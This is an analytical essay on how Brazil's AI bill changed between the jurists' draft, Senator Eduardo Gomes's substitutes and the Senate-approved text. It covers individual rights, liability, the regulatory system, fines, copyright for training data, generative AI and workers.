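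The change matters most for indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts some people at a disadvantage. Suppose a lender's system marks down certain postcodes and so rejects far more Black applicants. Pacheco's bill treats this as discrimination unless the rule has a reasonable and legitimate justification. Under the approved text, it is discrimination only if the rule is itself abusive or unlawful. Pacheco's bill required the lender to justify the rule, but the approved text seems to require the applicant to show what is wrong with it. Courts could soften this in consumer cases, where they can already shift the burden of proof.

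Gomes's rights chapter gives people a right not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination and to have biases corrected. Brazil's data protection law (LGPD) uses the same two adjectives, which do not give permission to discriminate, and the jurists also allowed justified distinctions between people. But the jurists' article 12 went beyond an individual right by banning the use of any system that might lead to direct, indirect, illegal or abusive discrimination.

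### Groups, children and other vulnerable people

Gomes also extended the chapter's rights to affected groups, including those that a system affects only indirectly. The jurists had given these rights to affected "persons", who could defend them collectively in court. Group rights could help where the harm is visible only across many cases, as with the postcodes. However, Gomes does not specify in any of his texts who may ask for an explanation on a group's behalf.

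Gomes also strengthened the rules for systems intended for vulnerable groups. The jurists' draft required designs that let children, older people and disabled people understand the system and their rights. The June text requires transparency throughout a system's life, language suited to the users' age and cognitive capacity, and regard for their best interests. It also makes the full protection of children one of the law's principles. The approved text keeps these provisions.

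The main weakness is the word "intended", because a general chatbot that many children use is not necessarily intended for them. Coalizão Direitos na Rede would extend the rule to every system that affects vulnerable groups, which would close this gap but could require child-friendly language in many products. Gomes rejected an amendment by Senator Nelsinho Trad on safety measures for systems that converse with users, because he thought the subject needed wider debate and perhaps its own law. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) points out that the approved text defines vulnerability but not "vulnerable group", the term it uses most.

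### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan through a bank's app, and an automated system refuses her. She asks why, disagrees with the answer and wants a human to review the decision.

Under the jurists' draft, a bank that used an AI system to decide on loans would have to tell a woman before she applied that the decision was automated and what kinds of data it would use. If it refused her the loan, it would have fifteen days, or thirty in a complex case, to explain the refusal and how the criteria applied to her. If the system had relied on an old debt she had since paid, she could correct the record. If it had judged her mainly by her neighbourhood, she could argue that it had failed to consider her as an individual. She could also ask for human review, since the refusal of a loan would normally have a significant effect on her interests, and the bank could decline only if review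 was impossible.

The June text still requires the bank to tell her in advance that she is dealing with AI. But credit scoring is not on its high-risk list, an omission that Gomes treated as deliberate in July. Unless the loan counts as an essential private service, which is on the list, she would have to show that the refusal had relevant legal effects. The bank could answer that nobody has a legal right to a loan and that the refusal left her legal position unchanged. If she won, she would get a fairly full explanation, excluding any trade secrets, and could ask for a review unless it took disproportionate effort. If she lost, she could still invoke the general right to human participation, though the text doesn't say what a bank must do to respect it.

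Under the approved text, an applicant refused a loan can't rely on the effects of the refusal or on a general right to human participation. She has to show that the system is high risk, either because the loan is an essential service or because regulators have added credit scoring to the high-risk list. Otherwise, she has a right to know that she is dealing with AI, protection against abusive or unlawful discrimination, and her existing rights under the LGPD.

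The LGPD already lets people request a review of fully automated decisions that affect their interests, expressly including decisions about their credit profile. They can also ask what criteria were used, subject to trade secrecy. But the review need not involve a human, because President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019. For this borrower, the approved text adds little to current law beyond the notice. The notice could still help her use her existing rights. Data Privacy Brasil cites a digital bank's refusal of credit as a decision that people may not realise was automated.

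### A uniform minimum or a loss of rights

When Gomes presented the November text, he told the committee that it focused on high-risk technology but was not guided exclusively by the level of risk. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he said it kept a "minimum and uniform" set of instruments to guarantee rights and impose general obligations.

This is accurate, but the minimum is small. The approved text gives everyone three rights, of which notice is the main addition, since privacy largely restates the LGPD and non-discrimination overlaps with existing law. Gomes's reports also show the direction of the changes. He wrote in July of slimming down basic rights and in November of reinforcing a risk-based logic.

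Gomes justifies the change on grounds of legal certainty. A company can check a list of high-risk uses before it launches a product, but it can't always predict how the product will affect each person. The jurists' right to an explanation was also too broad, as the music app example shows. But Gomes could have fixed that by limiting explanations to results that significantly affect someone, the test the jurists already used for contestation.

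The approved text also makes the affected person bear much of the uncertainty. She needs to know that a system is high risk before she can demand an explanation, but the company may never have assessed it, because the preliminary assessment is voluntary. Only companies with high-risk systems must now tell people how to exercise their rights, whereas in June this duty applied to every company. A company that wrongly thinks its system is not high risk will not tell people how to complain, and those people may first have to persuade a regulator to reclassify the system.

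Data Privacy Brasil, a digital-rights group co-founded by the commission member Bruno Bioni, supported the November text in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). It regretted setbacks for workers but thought the text sought a balance between innovation and fundamental rights. By then, Gomes had removed the "relevant legal effects" trigger.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede calls the list of rights non-negotiable, but it too accepts that rights should vary with risk. It disagrees with Gomes mainly about people harmed by systems not classed as high risk. The coalition wants the Chamber to restore human review and participation for everyone, and to allow the other rights reserved for high-risk systems wherever someone can show danger or actual harm. A person's rights would then depend partly on what the system did to them, as in the jurists' draft. But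 "danger" is vague, and companies and courts would find it easier to apply the jurists' test of a significant effect on a person's interests.

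## Liability, regulators, copyright and work

Gomes dropped the jurists' special rules on civil liability and went back to existing law. Compensation for people who have lost money, work or health because of an AI system depends on civil liability, since an explanation or a human review can correct a wrong result but doesn't make up for those losses.

### Liability

In an ordinary Brazilian claim for damages, the victim must prove the harm, that the defendant caused it, and that the defendant acted carelessly or deliberately. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove fault, so a company must pay for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under presumed fault, the court assumes that the company was careless unless the company proves otherwise.

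Article 27 of the jurists' draft made providers and operators strictly liable for harm caused by high-risk and excessive-risk systems, and presumed they were at fault when other systems caused harm. Pacheco explains this as part of the bill's general approach of setting rules according to risk. A company could avoid liability if it proved that it had not released, used or profited from the system, or if the harm came solely from the victim, a third party or an outside event beyond its control.

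Gomes's June text applies the Consumer Protection Code to consumer cases and the Civil Code to other cases. His stated reason is that much AI is already a settled part of daily life and that experience has shown the two codes to be adequate. The approved text keeps this approach.

That experience comes mostly from spellcheckers and spam filters, which seldom hurt anyone. It offers less support for dropping strict liability for the most dangerous uses, where the jurists had proposed it. Gomes had also narrowed the high-risk list, so strict liability would have covered fewer systems and been less burdensome to keep.

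The change in liability rules mainly affects people harmed by a private company that has sold them nothing. Consumers lose little, because the Consumer Protection Code already makes suppliers strictly liable for defective products and services, and the jurists' draft left those rules in place. The code also protects bystanders injured by a defective product, so a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car could rely on it. People harmed by a public body can usually rely on the Constitution, which makes the state liable without proof of fault.

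Suppose recruitment software misreads a woman's CV and an employer rejects her. Under the jurists' draft, once she proved her loss and its cause, the employer and the software company would each have to pay for its share of the harm. Under the June text, she would also have to prove fault unless a judge applied the Civil Code clause that imposes strict liability on inherently risky activities. Judges would have to consider the system's high-risk status when applying that clause, so she would have a good argument, but the companies could contest it.

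A man whom an AI-written article wrongly calls a criminal would probably be worse off under the substitute. The system is unlikely to be high risk, so the jurists' draft would have presumed fault and required the website to show that it had taken care. Under the Civil Code, he would normally have to prove that the website was careless, although the website holds most of the evidence.

The June text gives both victims some help. A judge "shall" reverse the burden of proof, "at their discretion", if the victim lacks the means to prove the case or if the way the system works makes causation too hard to prove. This wording is contradictory because it makes the reversal both mandatory and optional. But it expressly covers causation, which may be harder to prove than carelessness when nobody outside the company can see how a system reached its result. Under the jurists' strict liability, the job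 applicant would still have had to prove causation herself.

### One regulator or many

The jurists' draft left the executive to name a single central authority to apply the law, which would coordinate with sector regulators through a permanent forum. Gomes gave those regulators much more power. Under his SIA, they apply the law in their own fields, and a central authority coordinates them.

The June text lets the coordinating authority issue binding general rules on:

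- what organisations must publish about their use of AI;
- the certification of high-risk systems;
- impact assessments;
- the reporting of serious incidents.

Sector regulators write more specific rules within that framework and have precedence on technical questions in the markets they regulate. The coordinator can comment on their draft rules but can't block them. A federal mediation chamber settles disputes between these bodies. In fields without a regulator, the coordinator makes the rules, inspects and imposes penalties itself. The Central Bank would therefore supervise a bank's AI, while the coordinator would probably supervise a clothing shop's.

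Like the jurists' draft, the June text left the choice of coordinator to the executive, but it added a requirement that the body have technical and decision-making autonomy. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD (2024), had already commented on Gomes's preliminary text, supporting his hybrid system and arguing that the ANPD was the best body to lead it. Gomes named the ANPD as coordinator in November.

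He explained the design to the committee on 28 November, in a speech recorded in Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He said that a centralising agency could add bureaucracy without giving rights the protection they needed, whereas the SIA would use Brazil's existing regulators. He also said that the ANPD would need investment and restructuring to take on the work. This condition is important because the ANPD would have to supervise every field that no other regulator covers, as well as coordinate the regulators of the rest.

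Some senators feared that the ANPD's powers would overlap with those of other regulators. In December Gomes partly accepted amendments by Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus to make clear that the ANPD would regulate only where no sector regulator existed. Data Privacy Brasil's *Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025), a legal opinion, considers whether Brazilian law has a concept of a "residual regulator" and how that role fits with the power to set parameters that sector regulators must follow.

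Gomes's reasoning is sound for banking or telecommunications, where the regulators know the companies and the technology, but the arrangement is harder for an individual to use. The jurists' authority would have considered petitions from people whose complaints an operator had failed to resolve, while the June text's list of powers has no such procedure. It does add a channel for anonymous reports, and it lets the authority order independent audits and approve research institutions for access to data. These powers may uncover more wrongdoing than individual complaints would, but they do less to help a particular victim.

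Gomes rejected Senator Laércio Oliveira's proposal to add employers' confederations to the SIA, because he saw the system as a way to coordinate public bodies and not as a forum for representing different sectors. Industry may still have some representation, since Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) lists self-regulation bodies among the SIA's members, alongside state bodies and specialists. Gomes also added a clause under which the SIA will periodically study whether the law needs updating.

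### Fines

The approved text keeps the fines from the jurists' draft, which are capped at R$50 million per infringement and, for private companies, at 2% of the group's turnover in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes.

The jurists' wording seems to cap fines at R$50 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of R$500 million could pay at most R$10 million. For a company with a turnover of R$10 billion, 2% would be R$200 million, but the fine would stop at R$50 million. Gomes's June text inserts an "or" before the 2%, in a sentence that is no longer quite grammatical. If this makes the two limits alternatives, the larger company could be fined R$200 million. For a technology multinational, the added "or" could affect the fine more than most of the twelve criteria for setting it.

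The other penalties in the June text also come from the jurists' draft: warnings, publication of the infringement, exclusion from regulatory trials, suspension of a system and bans on processing particular databases. Anyone who supplies or uses a banned system must receive at least a fine, and a company must also have its activities suspended. Gomes added a provision that public bodies can receive every penalty except the fine. In December he rejected another amendment on penalties, proposed by Jesus, because it was similar to four he had already considered.

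### Copyright

Text and data mining is the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns, and developers use it to train AI models. The jurists wanted to make such mining easier. Pacheco's justification describes data as a common good that should circulate for training without harming copyright owners.

| Question | Jurists' draft | June 2024 report | Approved text |
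|---|---|---|---|
| Who may mine works without permission? | Research and news organisations, museums, archives and libraries; others with lawful access who do not publish the works | Research, news and educational organisations, museums, archives and libraries, for non-commercial purposes | Scientific, research and educational institutions, among others, for non-commercial purposes |
| Must developers disclose the protected works they use? | No rule | Yes | Yes |
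| Can owners refuse? | No rule | Yes, outside the exception | Yes, outside the exception |
| Must developers pay? | No rule | For commercial systems, on terms to be tested in a regulatory trial | Yes, outside the exception |

Article 42 of the jurists' draft did not allow data mining that unjustifiably harmed copyright owners' economic interests or competed with the normal exploitation of their works. An illustrator could argue that an image generator trained on her drawings does both. But she would have to find out that the company had used them, and the draft didn't require the company to tell her.

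Gomes reversed the starting point for commercial developers. His June text requires them to say which protected works they used, and lets owners refuse such use. It also excludes research institutions with ties to for-profit AI companies from the exception, so that a company can't avoid the rules by having an affiliated laboratory collect the data. A company that punishes an owner for refusing, for instance by treating the owner worse in another of its services, breaks competition law. This would protect a newspaper that refuses to let a search company train on its articles but still needs the search traffic.

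The June text left payment to a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which a public authority would work out the terms for commercial systems. Those terms would reflect the developer's economic power, how much it used the works and whether its product competed with them. Foreign owners living abroad would be paid only if their country gave Brazilians equivalent protection. Article 65 of the approved text instead requires anyone who uses protected works to develop AI to pay the owners, who can negotiate individually or collectively, or license their works for free.

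These rules give creators much of what they had asked for. A letter to senators published by the record-industry association Pro-Música Brasil (2024) demands payment and prior authorisation for mining. It also argues against new copyright exceptions and against intellectual property protection for AI-generated content. Gomes met the demand for payment but kept a copyright exception, and he gave owners a right to refuse mining instead of requiring developers to ask first.

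That last difference could matter a great deal. Brazil's copyright law already requires an author's prior and express authorisation to use a work, but a developer could argue that a special right to refuse implies that silence is consent, at least if the developer pays. A refusal may also come too late to help much, because it is hard to remove a work's influence from a model already trained on it. Jesus proposed an amendment to let owners refuse the use of individual works and do so by automated means, arguing that this would remove practical barriers for them. Gomes rejected the amendment in the plenary.

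In the committee, Jesus had also proposed a wider mining exception for research or the development of AI that was not confined to particular kinds of institution. Gomes rejected this too. He accepted one other copyright amendment in full and seven in part, saying he wanted to balance the affected sectors' interests without unduly restricting authors' rights.

Artists lobbied in person until the end. A group led by the businesswoman Paula Lavigne met Pacheco and the government's leader in Congress, Randolfe Rodrigues, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*. Technology companies' main target was the entry for internet platforms on the high-risk list, which Gomes removed, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*.

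Opponents of the copyright rules have since taken their case to the Chamber. They argue that detailed disclosure would be costly and could reveal a small company's main competitive advantage. They suggest requiring developers only to name the database they used. They also want the mining exception to cover companies, because Brazilian developers could otherwise find it harder to train models than their foreign rivals do. The concern about small companies is reasonable, particularly since the payment rule isn't limited to generative AI. It could apply to a program that searches medical articles for drug interactions as well as to one that imitates singers. Limiting payment to generative systems would partly address this concern and still protect the creators those systems compete with directly.

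The Chamber could still delete the whole copyright section. IAB Nacional's *Indicação 76/2026* (2026), from the copyright committee of a national lawyers' institute, addresses this possibility. Without the section, creators would have to rely on general copyright law, which requires authorisation but has no specific provisions on training AI.

### General-purpose and generative AI

The jurists finished their draft days after the release of ChatGPT. The draft barely mentions general-purpose systems and has no rules for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code. Gomes added both categories to bring the bill closer to international rules and to respond to other bills on manipulated images.

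The June text would require developers of general-purpose models to test for foreseeable harm, use only lawfully collected data, reduce energy use and run a quality management system. They would have to keep the technical documentation available to the authority for ten years and give usable instructions to companies that build on their models. Developers who offer a model as an online service would also have to cooperate with those companies to reduce risks. A company that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool, for example, needs this help because it usually can't inspect the underlying model.

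By December Gomes had limited the main duties to general-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk, roughly the potential for wide harm to fundamental rights. When senators proposed further limits, he replied that this restriction was already clear (Senado Federal, *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial*, 2024). The restriction spares small developers heavy obligations. It also makes the definition of systemic risk decisive, because a developer has an incentive to argue that its model falls below the threshold.

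In other late changes, Gomes specified that developers must cooperate "to the extent of their participation", which makes it easier for a model's developer to leave problems to the company using the model. He also deleted an article that linked generative AI to the integrity of information, freedom of expression and access to information, and added a clause against reading the law in ways that restrict expression.

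Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Efraim Filho each proposed that a company's legal role should not change merely because it puts an existing system to a new use. But Gomes refused, arguing that a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. A chatbot that drafts holiday itineraries and one that screens asylum claims may run on the same model.

The June text also requires systems that generate synthetic content to attach an identifier, as Senator Vanderlan Cardoso had proposed, so that people can check whether the content is authentic, where it came from or how someone has changed it. The article sits among the measures for high-risk systems, but its wording covers any system that generates synthetic content, and Gomes's report says that all such content must carry a mark. The approved text keeps the requirement, subject to regulation, the context of use and the state of the art. The last condition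 is sensible, since a mark in an image file can survive where one in a short piece of text may not, but it also means that the rule will be weakest for content that is hard to mark. Gomes rejected Cardoso's proposal for longer sentences for people who use synthetic content to defame someone, because he wanted to keep criminal law out of the bill.

### Work and support for industry

The jurists' draft treats workers mainly as people whom AI systems assess. It classes AI used for hiring and performance monitoring as high risk. It also lists respect for labour rights among the law's foundations, but has no section on jobs that AI might replace.

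Gomes added a section on workers in June. It instructs the SIA's council of regulators to work with the labour ministry on guidelines to reduce job losses and other harm to workers, increase benefits such as safer workplaces, and strengthen collective bargaining. Another article requires governments to run programmes that help affected workers retrain and find new jobs. The section doesn't give workers a claim against their employers or prohibit a company from replacing a whole department with AI.

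The December negotiations did little to change that. On 28 November Gomes had partly accepted six amendments on training, from Fabiano Contarato, Lucas and Jesus. On 5 December he kept only Contarato's and rejected the other five. The guideline on continuous training stayed in the text, so this reversal may have removed little of substance. He also rejected three new amendments, from Marcos Rogério and the Workers' Party senators Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho. He said the section offered minimum guarantees and only guided public policy, so that the executive could develop the debate. Data Privacy Brasil had already regretted setbacks for workers in the November text, so at least some of the losses came before the final week.

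Companies received more concrete support. The substitute set simplified rules for research and public-interest projects, gave small firms special criteria and priority access to regulatory trials, and included incentives for data centres. However, Gomes rejected tax-free zones for data centres because cheap imports could hurt Brazilian equipment makers.
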